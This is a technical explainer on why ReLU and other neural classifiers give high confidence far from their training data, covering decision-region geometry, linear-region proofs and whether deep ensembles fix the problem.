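# Why neural classifiers are confident far from their training data, and what ensembling changes

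## What confidence, decision regions and ensembles are

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign an image to a digit from 0 to 9, or a patient's record to "will survive" or "will die". A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes the weights on labelled examples. The network gives a probability along with a class, and people who deploy such systems use that probability to decide which outputs to accept and which to pass to a human. When an input resembles nothing in the training data, the network still returns one of its classes, often with a probability close to 1. A standard remedy for this overconfidence is to average the outputs of several separately trained networks, called an ensemble, but researchers disagree about how much this helps.

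### From logits to confidence

Take a classifier with two classes, A and B. For each input its last layer produces two raw scores, the logits, one per class. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)}}$$

Suppose the logits are 3 for class A and −1 for class B. Then $e^3$ is about 20.09 and $e^{-1}$ about 0.37, so class A gets a probability of 20.09 / 20.45, or 0.982. The probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 103 and 99 also give 0.982. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.881 and a difference of 8 gives 0.9997. Confidence is the highest class probability, here 0.982. With two classes, it is never below 0.5.

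The probabilities always sum to 1 over the listed classes. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can't assign probability to "neither", so it has to split the probability for a photograph of a truck between cat and dog. The exponential doesn't make an even split more likely. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small additions to the logits can change the output substantially. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

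A network of this kind is a discriminator. It learns the probability of a class given an input, $p(y \mid x)$, but not the distribution of the inputs, $p(x)$. The usual training objective favors high probability on the correct class at the training inputs and has no term for inputs elsewhere, so a discriminator has no quantity that directly measures how unusual an input is. Its confidence often still drops on unusual inputs as a by-product. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with showing that this drop can help detect such inputs without any model of $p(x)$.

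### Decision regions and linear regions

A decision region is the set of all inputs to which a classifier gives the same class. If the input is a patient's temperature and heart rate, the input space is a plane, and the classifier divides all of it between its classes, including the part where the heart rate is 10,000. A region can be closed, meaning that another class's region surrounds it, or open, meaning that it extends without limit in at least one direction.

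An input's decision region determines which class has the largest logit, but not by how much. A region could extend to infinity with a confidence of 0.55 throughout, so to infer high confidence from an unbounded region, we also need to know how the logits grow.

Most of the theory on that step concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise. For example, a unit computing $\max(0, x-1)$ is zero up to $x=1$ and rises in a straight line after it. Layers of such units combine into a function with many more pieces, but every piece is still affine, meaning linear plus a constant. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) describe how the network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided convex pieces, called linear regions,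 and how every logit is a single affine function on each of them. Linear regions differ from decision regions, since a decision region can include many linear regions and a decision boundary can run through the middle of one.

The description covers convolutional and residual networks too, as long as their units are piecewise linear. It leaves out networks with smooth units such as the GELU, a curved relative of the ReLU. (The digit classifier that gave noise 91% used GELUs, so high confidence on meaningless input is not peculiar to ReLU networks.)

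### Two reasons for a probability of 0.5

Suppose the classifier gives a patient a 0.5 chance of survival. The training data may have included many patients with nearly the same record, half of whom died. The classes overlap there, and more records of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. This is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. Or the training data may have included no such patients, and more data might well move the estimate to 0.95 or 0.05. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard reference on this distinction.

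In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its input features. For example, adding a blood test to the patients' records may reveal a cause for some of what looked like chance.

Even so, a user has a good reason to want the second kind of uncertainty to rise away from the training data. For familiar inputs, a held-out test set shows how often predictions made with 0.98 confidence are right. Far from the data, 0.98 is an extrapolation that nobody has checked. Hein and colleagues treat low confidence there as a minimal requirement for any classifier, so that a self-driving car can fall back on other sensors and a doctor can look at the diagnosis again. Uncertainty from overlapping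 classes calls for a different response, such as a better measurement, because a doctor who looked again would face the same ambiguous record.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) create OOD inputs by multiplying one feature by increasingly large factors, so these inputs are also far from the training data. Other OOD inputs can be close to it. Patients from another hospital come from a different distribution, but many of them may have records similar to those in the training data, and there is no reason to expect a classifier to be less confident about those patients.

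A single network's probabilities can't show whether its uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or from randomness in the outcomes, since either can produce a probability of 0.5. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) reports this objection for the uniform distribution, which looks the same whether the learner knows nothing or knows for certain that all outcomes are equally likely.

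### What several networks add

The usual recipe for a neural ensemble comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Train $M$ networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different random order, then average their probabilities:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

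Each network in an ensemble is called a member, and the recommended default is five members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results when they trained each member on its own random resample of the data. Five members take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five.

The hope with this recipe is that the members will agree where there are training data to constrain them, and differ elsewhere because of their random starts. However, the training does not ensure that they differ.

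Three numbers describe what the members do at an input. The vote share is the fraction of members that choose a given class. Predictive entropy measures how spread out the averaged probabilities are:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c} \bar p_c \log_2 \bar p_c$$

Predictive entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, reaching 1 bit for two classes. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions. It measures how much the members disagree, so it serves as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty.

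If five members all give class A probability 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. If three members instead give class A probability 1 and the other two give it probability 0, the average is 0.6 and the predictive entropy is $-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4$, or 0.971 bits. Each member's own entropy is then zero, so the mutual information is also 0.971 bits. The table adds two more cases.

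| Members' probabilities for A | Average | Vote share for A | Predictive entropy (bits) | Members' average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 five times | 0.5 | tie | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 3/5 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.52 | 3/5 | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.028 |
| 0.982 five times | 0.982 | 5/5 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0 |

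Mutual information is worth using because it puts the first two rows at opposite extremes, while predictive entropy hardly distinguishes them. The third row shows a weakness of mutual information that Gillis and Trappenberg also describe. The vote is still three to two, but mutual information is almost zero because each member is only mildly confident.

The last row matters most here. Five members that extrapolate in the same direction produce high confidence, low entropy and no mutual information, whether or not there was any training data nearby. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* argues that mutual information measures divergence rather than ignorance, and the two differ when members agree on an input far from the training data.

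Entropy is highest when probability is spread evenly across the classes and lowest when one class has all of it, as Ulmer (2024) describes in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, write that entropy is low when the probability is spread evenly, and Ulmer and Cinà call it maximal when one class has all of it. Both sentences reverse the relationship, although the formulas beside them are standard.

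### How to score a detector

Any of these numbers can be used to detect OOD inputs by flagging those with high uncertainty. The usual measure of how well this works is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random OOD input has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. For example, suppose three familiar inputs have uncertainties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20, and three OOD inputs have 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The OOD input has the higher uncertainty in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to have lower uncertainty than familiar ones.

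Because the AUROC only compares ranks, it can be high even when confidence on OOD inputs is absurdly high. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 on the noise images with an average confidence of 91%, since real digits got even higher confidence. But a rule that accepted everything above 0.8 would have accepted more than half of the noise images, because the average could not otherwise reach 0.91. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published scores for plain softmax confidence that include values from 0.73 to 0.99. Confidence therefore does carry information about unfamiliarity, but these scores don't show that any particular threshold is safe.

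Hendrycks and Gimpel add that the AUROC is not ideal when one group is much rarer than the other. For example, if one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs but wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones, fewer than one in a hundred of the inputs it flags are actually OOD.

### The claim about ensembles

In November 2020 Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà offered an explanation for why a range of uncertainty methods had failed to identify unfamiliar patients in intensive-care records. They argued that discriminators separate the input space into decision regions that may be open, which creates "large areas with high confidence where no training data were observed". They added that any method that aggregates several predictions "will only enlarge the areas with low confidence", because slightly different decision boundaries overlap, and is "unlikely to remove this effect entirely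 and reliably". They present this as an intuition, illustrated with one network on a toy problem, and do not prove it in the paper.

Trained networks would support the first part if they had open regions where confidence stays high or rises as inputs move away from the data. A network whose confidence falls back towards an even split between classes would count against it, and Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored training points, behave this way. So the first part cannot hold for every neural classifier, and the remaining question is whether it holds for the standard ones. It also cannot apply in full to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far an image can move from the data. A statement about infinite distance does not directly settle how a network behaves within that range.

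The second part combines a flat assertion with a heavily hedged one. "Only enlarge" would be false, at least relative to a single member, if there were inputs where that member had low confidence and the average had high confidence. The hedged half is much harder to refute. One remaining confident area is enough to make "entirely" false, and a cure that works in some training runs but fails in others is not reliable. The hedged half would still hold if ensembles greatly improved on single networks, so a rise in AUROC is not evidence against it. Evidence against it would be ordinary ensembles whose confidence drops everywhere away from the data, run after run.

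Evidence for the claim would be areas without data where all the members give the same class a high probability, as in the last row of the table. A small area like this found by deliberate search supports the claim as worded, but it should worry a user only if real inputs, or an attacker's, are likely to land there. Ulmer and colleagues also say that their pessimism applies less when the members arrive at diverse solutions, because their decision regions then overlap less and their disagreement raises the uncertainty.

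## Check which decision regions are open

A classifier without a "none of these" option assigns a class to every possible input. If the inputs can be any real numbers, its decision regions must cover an infinite space, so at least one region must be open. If all of them were closed, a large enough ball would contain them all, because there are finitely many classes, and every input outside the ball would have no class.

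This covering argument applies to any classifier. In the plane of temperatures and heart rates, a network could surround the survivors' records with a closed curve and assign everything outside it to "will die". A heart rate of 10,000 would then lie in the "will die" region, and no choice of weights could close both regions. So if a classifier has low confidence at a heart rate of 10,000, that comes from its logits being nearly equal there, not from the shape of its regions.

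An extra class for unfamiliar inputs doesn't remove the need for an open region, but that region can belong to the extra class. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this happens in almost every direction for one design. In an ordinary classifier, at least one of the real classes must have an open region. Whether the others do too depends largely on the network's width, meaning the number of units in its layers.

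### How many boundaries enclose a point

On a plane, two straight lines can't enclose a point, but three can, by forming a triangle. In three dimensions it takes four planes, and in $d$ dimensions it takes at least $d+1$ flat boundaries. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, give a short proof. Suppose there are at most $d$ boundaries, and write the conditions for being on the inner side of all of them as $Ax < b$, with one row of the matrix $A$ per boundary. Let $x$ be a point that meets every condition. If $A$ is invertible, some point $w$ lies on all the boundaries at once, so $Aw = b$. Moving from $x$ directly away from $w$ gives

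$$A\big(x + \lambda(x-w)\big) = Ax + \lambda(Ax - b).$$

Every entry of $Ax - b$ is negative, so the conditions still hold for every positive $\lambda$. If $A$ isn't invertible, some direction is parallel to all the boundaries, and moving along it never crosses one. Either way, the region contains a path from $x$ to infinity.

A ReLU network can bend its boundaries, but the same count matters. Here is a network on the plane with three hidden units and two classes:

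$$z_A - z_B = 1 - \max(0,x) - \max(0,y) - \max(0,-x-y)$$

The classifier predicts class A where the three terms add up to less than 1, and these points form a hexagon around the origin. Without the third unit, the difference is 1 wherever $x$ and $y$ are both negative, so the classifier also predicts A at (−1000, −1000), and A's region is open.

### Networks no wider than their input

Gori and Scarselli (1998), in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?*, proved a version of this for networks of sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If such a network has no more hidden units than inputs, the surfaces separating its classes are open. With more hidden units the surfaces can be closed, but checking whether they are is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. Gori and Scarselli concluded that these networks are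 "definitely not adequate" for tasks where a system must reliably reject inputs, such as verification. A system that verifies one person's signature, for example, should reject everything else, so its "accept" region should be closed.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and it affects the two possible answers differently. One direction in which the class keeps the highest score is enough to show that a region of a ReLU network is open. A given direction is easy to check, because a straight line crosses only finitely many linear regions and the highest-scoring class in the last one is easy to compute. Showing that a region is closed requires ruling out every direction.

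Beise and colleagues extended the result on narrow networks to any depth. Their theorem requires that no layer, including the output layer, has more units than there are inputs. The units must be ReLUs or have a continuous output that always rises or always falls as their input increases. Under these conditions, every separate piece of every decision region is unbounded.

The proof works backwards from the last layer. A class wins there if its logit beats each of the others, which gives one flat boundary per rival class, and that is too few to enclose a point. So the class's region is open in the space of the last hidden layer's outputs. The remaining step is to show that the earlier layers can't turn this into a closed piece in the input space. For ReLU networks there are two cases:

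- All the units are above zero throughout the piece. The hidden layers then act as a single invertible affine map, which carries an escape route in the last hidden layer back to the input.
- Some unit is at zero somewhere in the piece. Pushing that unit's input further below zero leaves its output at zero, so nothing later in the network changes. If this is the earliest layer with such a unit, the layers before it act as an invertible affine map, and the push corresponds to a straight line in the input space along which the class never changes.

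An approximation argument covers weight matrices that aren't invertible, and a topological argument covers smooth units such as sigmoids. The theorem doesn't cover the GELU, whose output falls before it rises.

Beise and colleagues also tested the threshold by training networks to tell points on an inner sphere from points on a larger sphere around it, which requires a closed region. They used inputs of 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions and one, two or ten layers, and trained each setting 100 times. No network whose layers were only as wide as the input reached 100% test accuracy. Some networks with one more unit per layer did, although a few of those settings in 8 and 20 dimensions never succeeded. On images of handwritten digits, however, networks much narrower than the 784-pixel input classified every training image correctly, so high accuracy on such data doesn't rule out open regions.

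One extra unit helps only a little. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) proved in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* that, for all but exceptional decision thresholds, a ReLU network with $d$ inputs and a single hidden layer of $d+1$ units can have at most one closed piece per decision region. Such a network could enclose one cluster of a class, but not two separate ones.

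### Regions in one piece

Narrow layers can also force a region to be connected, meaning that a path inside the region links any two of its points. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) proves this for networks whose layers never get wider from the input to the last hidden layer. The proof assumes weight matrices of full rank and units such as the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The result doesn't hold for ordinary ReLUs. The paper gives a counterexample with two inputs and two units per layer, in which one class has two separate pieces, both unbounded, as the theorem of Beise and colleagues requires.

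Connectedness matters even for images, whose pixel values are bounded. If the examples of a class form two separate clusters, a connected region has to join them through inputs that belong to another class or to none. Nguyen and colleagues built such a case from one image of the digit 1. One class was the digit rotated by at most 5 degrees, and the other was the digit rotated by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. They trained a network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden units and found a path from an image tilted one way to one tilted the other way. The network put every image they sampled along the path in the "strongly tilted" class with high confidence, including images that looked nearly upright.

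### The hospital networks of 2020

The intensive-care networks of Ulmer and colleagues fall well inside these limits. Each patient record had 588 features: six statistics, such as the minimum and the mean, for each of 14 clinical variables in each of seven time windows. Ulmer and colleagues searched over possible settings and chose a hidden layer of 30 units for one hospital dataset and 75 for the other, then used the same sizes in the ensembles. Since the networks used ReLUs, every piece of both decision regions was open.

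A simpler argument gives a stronger result here. A first layer of 75 units computes only 75 weighted sums of the 588 features, so at least 588 − 75 = 513 independent directions leave all the sums unchanged. With 30 units, there are at least 558 such directions. Beise and colleagues mention this effect in a remark, and it holds for any type of unit. Any patient's record can move arbitrarily far in these directions without changing the network's output. If the network gives the original record a probability of 0.982, it also gives 0.982 to records arbitrarily far from the training data.

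Ensembling doesn't remove this blind spot unless the members' first layers have enough units in total. Five members with 75 first-layer units each compute 375 sums, which leaves at least 213 directions in which no member's output changes. With 30 units each, there are at least 438 such directions.

However, these directions change many features at once in exact proportions, and most of them soon lead to impossible records, such as one whose minimum heart rate is above its maximum. A data-entry error that multiplies one feature by 1,000 would normally change the sums. So although the blind spot certainly exists, it doesn't explain the poor results on real groups of patients.

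### What extra width does in practice

Extra width makes closed regions possible, but training doesn't necessarily produce them. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained networks on two clusters in the plane, centered at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). The networks had two hidden layers, each with 500 units, or 250 times the number of inputs. They were also trained to give both classes equal probability at points just outside the clusters. Within a square from −50 to 50 on each axis, they were still highly confident at many points far from both clusters. Results were similar with other layer sizes and somewhat less extreme with sigmoid units.

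The best evidence for a large image classifier comes from *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), which studied a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of images in each of three setups and looked for a path between the two images that stayed within their shared class. In one setup, the first image was a real photograph and the second was random noise that they had altered just enough for the network to put it in the same class. They found a path every time, so the region that contains a class's photographs seems to extend without a break into noise. They checked each path by sampling points along it, so they could have missed a narrow gap, and they tracked the class but not the confidence.

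### How much of a bounded box gets high confidence

When every feature has a minimum and a maximum, the possible inputs form a box, and it makes sense to ask what share of the box gets high confidence. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, derives lower bounds on such a share. They concern the outputs of the last hidden layer, called features of the network, and not its inputs. The final layer turns these features into logits with an affine function, so the boundary between two classes is flat in the feature space. At a distance $\delta$ from the boundary, the logits of two classes differ by

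$$|z_A - z_B| = \delta\,\lVert w_A - w_B\rVert,$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. A confidence of 0.9 requires a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. Only features in a slab around the boundary have a lower confidence than that.

Suppose the features fill a box that runs from $-a$ to $a$ in each of $n$ dimensions. The volume of a flat slice through this box is at most $\sqrt2\,(2a)^{n-1}$. The slab is $2\delta$ thick, so it takes up at most $\sqrt2\,\delta/a$ of the box, and the confident share is at least $1-\sqrt2\,\delta/a$.

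The size of the box determines whether this bound is informative. For one image classifier with 768 features, Yousefzadeh reports a box diameter of 110 and a smallest weight difference between two classes of 0.876. A confidence of 0.9 then requires a distance of 2.2 / 0.876, or about 2.5. If the diameter is the diagonal of the box, each side is 110 / √768, or about 4, and $a$ is about 2. The bound is then about −0.8, which is uninformative because a share can't be negative.

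The actual share could be small in this example. If a boundary passes through the center of the box and depends on many features, a random point's signed distance from it has a standard deviation of $a/\sqrt3$, or about 1.15. The slab reaches 2.2 standard deviations to either side, so about 3% of the box would have confidence above 0.9. This calculation treats a ten-class network as if it had two classes, and a boundary away from the center would give a larger share. Still, high confidence over most of the box doesn't follow from the geometry alone. Yousefzadeh writes that the confident regions far from the training data are "considerably large", but the paper gives no measurements, and its results section is a placeholder.

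The theorem is also wrong for more than two classes. Its proof assumes that the class behind the nearest boundary has the second-largest logit, but this isn't always true, as a later remark in the same paper correctly notes. Suppose the nearest boundary is at distance 1 with a weight difference of 3, and a third class has its boundary at distance 1.5 with a weight difference of 1. The winning logit then exceeds the other two by 3 and 1.5. According to the theorem, the confidence should be at least 0.91, but it is 0.79. A weaker version, which uses the smallest weight difference between any two classes, is correct.

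The more serious problem is that the box is in feature space. A network can stretch some parts of the input space and compress others, and many points in the box may not correspond to any input. Even if we knew exactly what share of the box gets high confidence, we would not know what share of possible images does.

Other methods work on the input box directly. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) computes a set that provably contains every input with a given kind of output, since finding the exact set is intractable in general. The paper applies this to a small classifier with two inputs, two layers of 200 units and an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, to find which inputs it accepts as familiar. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) also computes a set that lies entirely inside the exact one. For the same network,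 it takes 6.9 seconds to find an inner set with about 0.9 times the area of the accepted region, and 2.9 seconds to find an outer set with about 1.1 times the area. The same tools could bound the region where a two-class network has a confidence above 0.9, because this is also a linear condition on the logits. But two inputs are far fewer than 588, and *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) reports that methods based on guaranteed outer bounds still have trouble scaling.

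Random sampling is much easier. A sample of 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the box gives an estimate of the share with confidence above 0.9, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, however many features there are. But nearly all of a high-dimensional box is noise. Records of patients from another hospital or photographs of unknown objects come from a tiny part of it, and a user can't infer much about confidence there from the overall share, even if it is 1% or 99%.

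### An open region need not be a confident one

Since every classifier has an open region, openness alone can't produce the large areas of high confidence that Ulmer and colleagues infer from it. The radial basis function networks of Hein and colleagues have an open region, yet they are unsure far from their data. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) proves that a modified ReLU classifier can also have nearly uniform probabilities far from its training data. In the two-unit network above, class A's region is open, but the logit difference inside it is never more than 1, so the confidence in A never exceeds 0.73.

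Openness and confidence are more firmly linked in narrow networks. Grigsby and Lindsey state their theorem on unbounded regions for any threshold on a network's output, and a confidence of 0.9 is a logit difference of 2.2. So take a two-class ReLU network with at least two inputs and no hidden layer wider than the input. If it gives class A a probability above 0.9 anywhere, it also does so arbitrarily far away. But the boundary between the classes, if it exists, is also unbounded, so there are also inputs arbitrarily far away with a confidence of 0.5. The theorem doesn't determine how confident the network will be on a given unfamiliar input, because that depends on how the logits change on the way there.

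## Follow one network's confidence along a line away from the data

Along a straight line, each logit of a ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many bends, so its slope is constant after the last bend. Hein and colleagues used this fact to prove that confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction away from the data.

### A network with one input

Suppose the training data for class A lie at $x=1$ and those for class B at $x=-1$. With $r(t)=\max(0,t)$, take a network whose logits differ by

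$$z_A - z_B = 4r(x) - 4r(-x) - 6r(x-1.5).$$

The first two terms add up to $4x$. The third is zero up to $x=1.5$ and then subtracts 6 for every unit beyond that, so the difference is $4x$ up to 1.5 and $9-2x$ after that.

| $x$ | Logit difference | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | B | 0.982 |
| 1 | 4 | A | 0.982 |
| 1.5 | 6 | A | 0.998 |
| 3 | 3 | A | 0.953 |
| 4.5 | 0 | tie | 0.5 |
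| 6.5 | −4 | B | 0.982 |
| 10 | −11 | B | 0.99998 |

The network classifies all its training data correctly. At $x=10$ it predicts B with a confidence of 0.99998, higher than at B's training data, even though A's data are closer to this point. This far out, the outermost slope determines the class, and a slope of −2 gives B.

Suppose a user flags every input with a confidence below 0.9. To the right of the data, this rule flags inputs between 3.4 and 5.6 and accepts everything beyond 5.6.

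Nothing in the training data favors a slope of −2, because the unit $r(x-1.5)$ outputs zero at both training points and its coefficient therefore doesn't affect the training loss. With a coefficient of −4 instead of −6, the difference would stay at 6 and the confidence in A at 0.998, however far to the right x moved. Any coefficient other than −4 makes the difference grow without limit in favor of one class or the other, so no coefficient gives low confidence far to the right.

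### Why the bends run out

Call a ReLU unit "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we know which units are on, we can replace each ReLU with a multiplication by 1 or 0. For a network with one hidden layer, let $\Sigma$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the layers' weights and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the constants they add, the logits are

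$$z = W_2\,\Sigma\,(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 = Vx+a,$$

where $V = W_2\Sigma W_1$ and $a = W_2\Sigma b_1 + b_2$. This is a single affine function of $x$ for as long as the same units stay on. Each row of $V$ contains the slopes of one class's logit, with one slope per feature. As Ulmer and Cinà note, $V$ is also the matrix of the logits' derivatives, so standard software can compute the slopes at any input.

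The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a linear region. Each unit contributes one condition, such as $w\cdot x+b>0$, which holds on one side of a flat boundary. A set defined by such conditions is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In a deeper network, the second layer's inputs are affine functions of $x$ within each region of the first layer, so the second layer's units divide that region along further flat boundaries, and later layers divide the resulting regions in the same way. With $N$ hidden units there are at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

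For an input $x$, the point $\alpha x$ moves along a ray from the origin as $\alpha$ grows. It can't leave a linear region and return later, because the region is convex and would have to contain the whole stretch in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the point eventually enters one that it never leaves. The same argument works for a straight line from any other starting point, such as a patient's record.

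### Why confidence tends to 1

Let $v_k$ be the slopes of class $k$ in that last region. The logit of class $k$ at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$. Suppose $v_k\cdot x$ is largest for class A. Class A's lead over another class $c$ is then

$$z_A - z_c = \alpha\,(v_A-v_c)\cdot x + (a_A-a_c).$$

The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second is constant, so the lead grows without limit. The softmax function gives

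$$p_A = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{c\neq A} e^{-(z_A-z_c)}},$$

and every term in the sum tends to 0, so $p_A$ tends to 1.

The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Hein and colleagues state this for every region, but their proof uses it only for the region where the ray ends. Even if it holds, two classes can tie for the largest $v_k\cdot x$ in some directions. These directions lie on finitely many flat surfaces with no volume, so the result holds for "almost any" input.

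The theorem doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes high. In the example, a confidence of 0.999 requires a logit difference of 6.9, which class B reaches at $x=7.95$. With a smaller outer slope, this point would be further out. For two-layer ReLU networks, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output quickly approaches a straight line beyond the training data, along any direction from the origin. So at least for these networks, the output can get close to its final slope fairly near the data.

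A common fix for overconfidence is to divide all the logits by a constant, called the temperature. Hein and colleagues point out that this doesn't help far from the data. A temperature of 10 makes every lead ten times smaller, but the leads still grow without limit.

Their broader conclusion that techniques that work on a classifier's output can't identify these inputs is too strong as a general rule. In the example, a detector could flag $x=10$ because its logit difference of −11 is much larger in magnitude than any in training. But the difference at $x=6.5$ is −4, the same as at B's training data, so no rule based on the logit difference can tell $x=6.5$ apart from that data.

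### When two classes share their outer slopes

A large group of networks always violates the condition on slopes, although Hein and colleagues call it very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it. In these networks, the first layer has no more units than there are inputs, and no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'. Some directions therefore turn every first-layer unit off. Far enough along them, the logits are constant and all the slopes are zero. These directions fill a cone with positive volume, so the exception for ties doesn't cover them.

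The hospital networks of 2020, with 588 features and 30 or 75 hidden units, fit this description, but the cone is tiny. If the weights of the 30 units were at right angles to each other, all 30 would be off in only one of every $2^{30}$ directions, or about one in a billion. The confidence in the cone depends only on the constants, so it could have any value. Hein and colleagues are therefore wrong that violations are hardly imaginable, but this kind makes almost no difference in practice.

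For tabular data, it is more natural to increase one feature while the others stay the same, as when someone types an extra zero into a heart rate. Ulmer and Cinà adapted the theorem to this case. The record again ends up in a single linear region, where only the slopes for heart rate matter. Confidence tends to 1 if the classes have different slopes for that feature, even if one of the slopes is zero. For example, if the heart-rate slope is 0 for class A and 2 for class B, B's lead still grows as the heart rate rises. Ulmer and Cinà assume that no slope is zero, but about 6.3% of the points they plotted on a toy dataset violated this assumption.

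### Multiplying noise images

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on four image classifiers. They generated images of uniform random noise and multiplied each one by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They repeated this 10,000 times per network and always found a factor that worked. The multiplied images usually had pixel values above the maximum of 1, so they also reduced those values to 1.

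The training datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small color photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The last two columns come from a separate test in which Hein and colleagues smoothed the noise and stretched its contrast but didn't multiply it.

| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after projection | Mean confidence on test images | Mean confidence on smoothed noise |
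|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 0.991 | 0.463 |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 0.980 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 0.949 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.751 | 0.614 |

The median factors support the theorem and aren't extremely large. The same researchers had also trained networks to be unsure on noise. Those networks reached 99.9% confidence too, although the median factor was higher on three of the four datasets.

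The results after projection are more relevant to a real image classifier, because the projected images are valid inputs. But the theorem doesn't explain them, since an image leaves the ray when its values are cut off at 1. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at exactly 1, and at 28.1 about 96% do, so the images are almost white, with scattered darker or colored pixels. The test shows that it is easy to find valid nonsense images to which the network gives very high confidence, but not that typical unfamiliar images get such high confidence. The smoothed noise got lower confidence on average than the test images on every dataset.

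### Unfamiliar images can have the opposite effect

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions on unfamiliar images and texts often drift towards a constant. For a classifier with the usual training objective, this constant is close to the class frequencies in the training data, which are the best prediction that doesn't depend on the input.

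The experiments covered eight datasets and several kinds of unfamiliar input, such as corrupted photographs and sketches. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a small model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the small model could do this, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the constant. The trend held for both convolutional networks and transformers, except on adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network.

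Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the signal inside the network. In the later layers, a trained network's weights respond strongly to the small set of directions along which familiar inputs produce features. Features from unfamiliar inputs fit these directions less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The constants that each layer adds then dominate the output, and on their own they give roughly the class frequencies.

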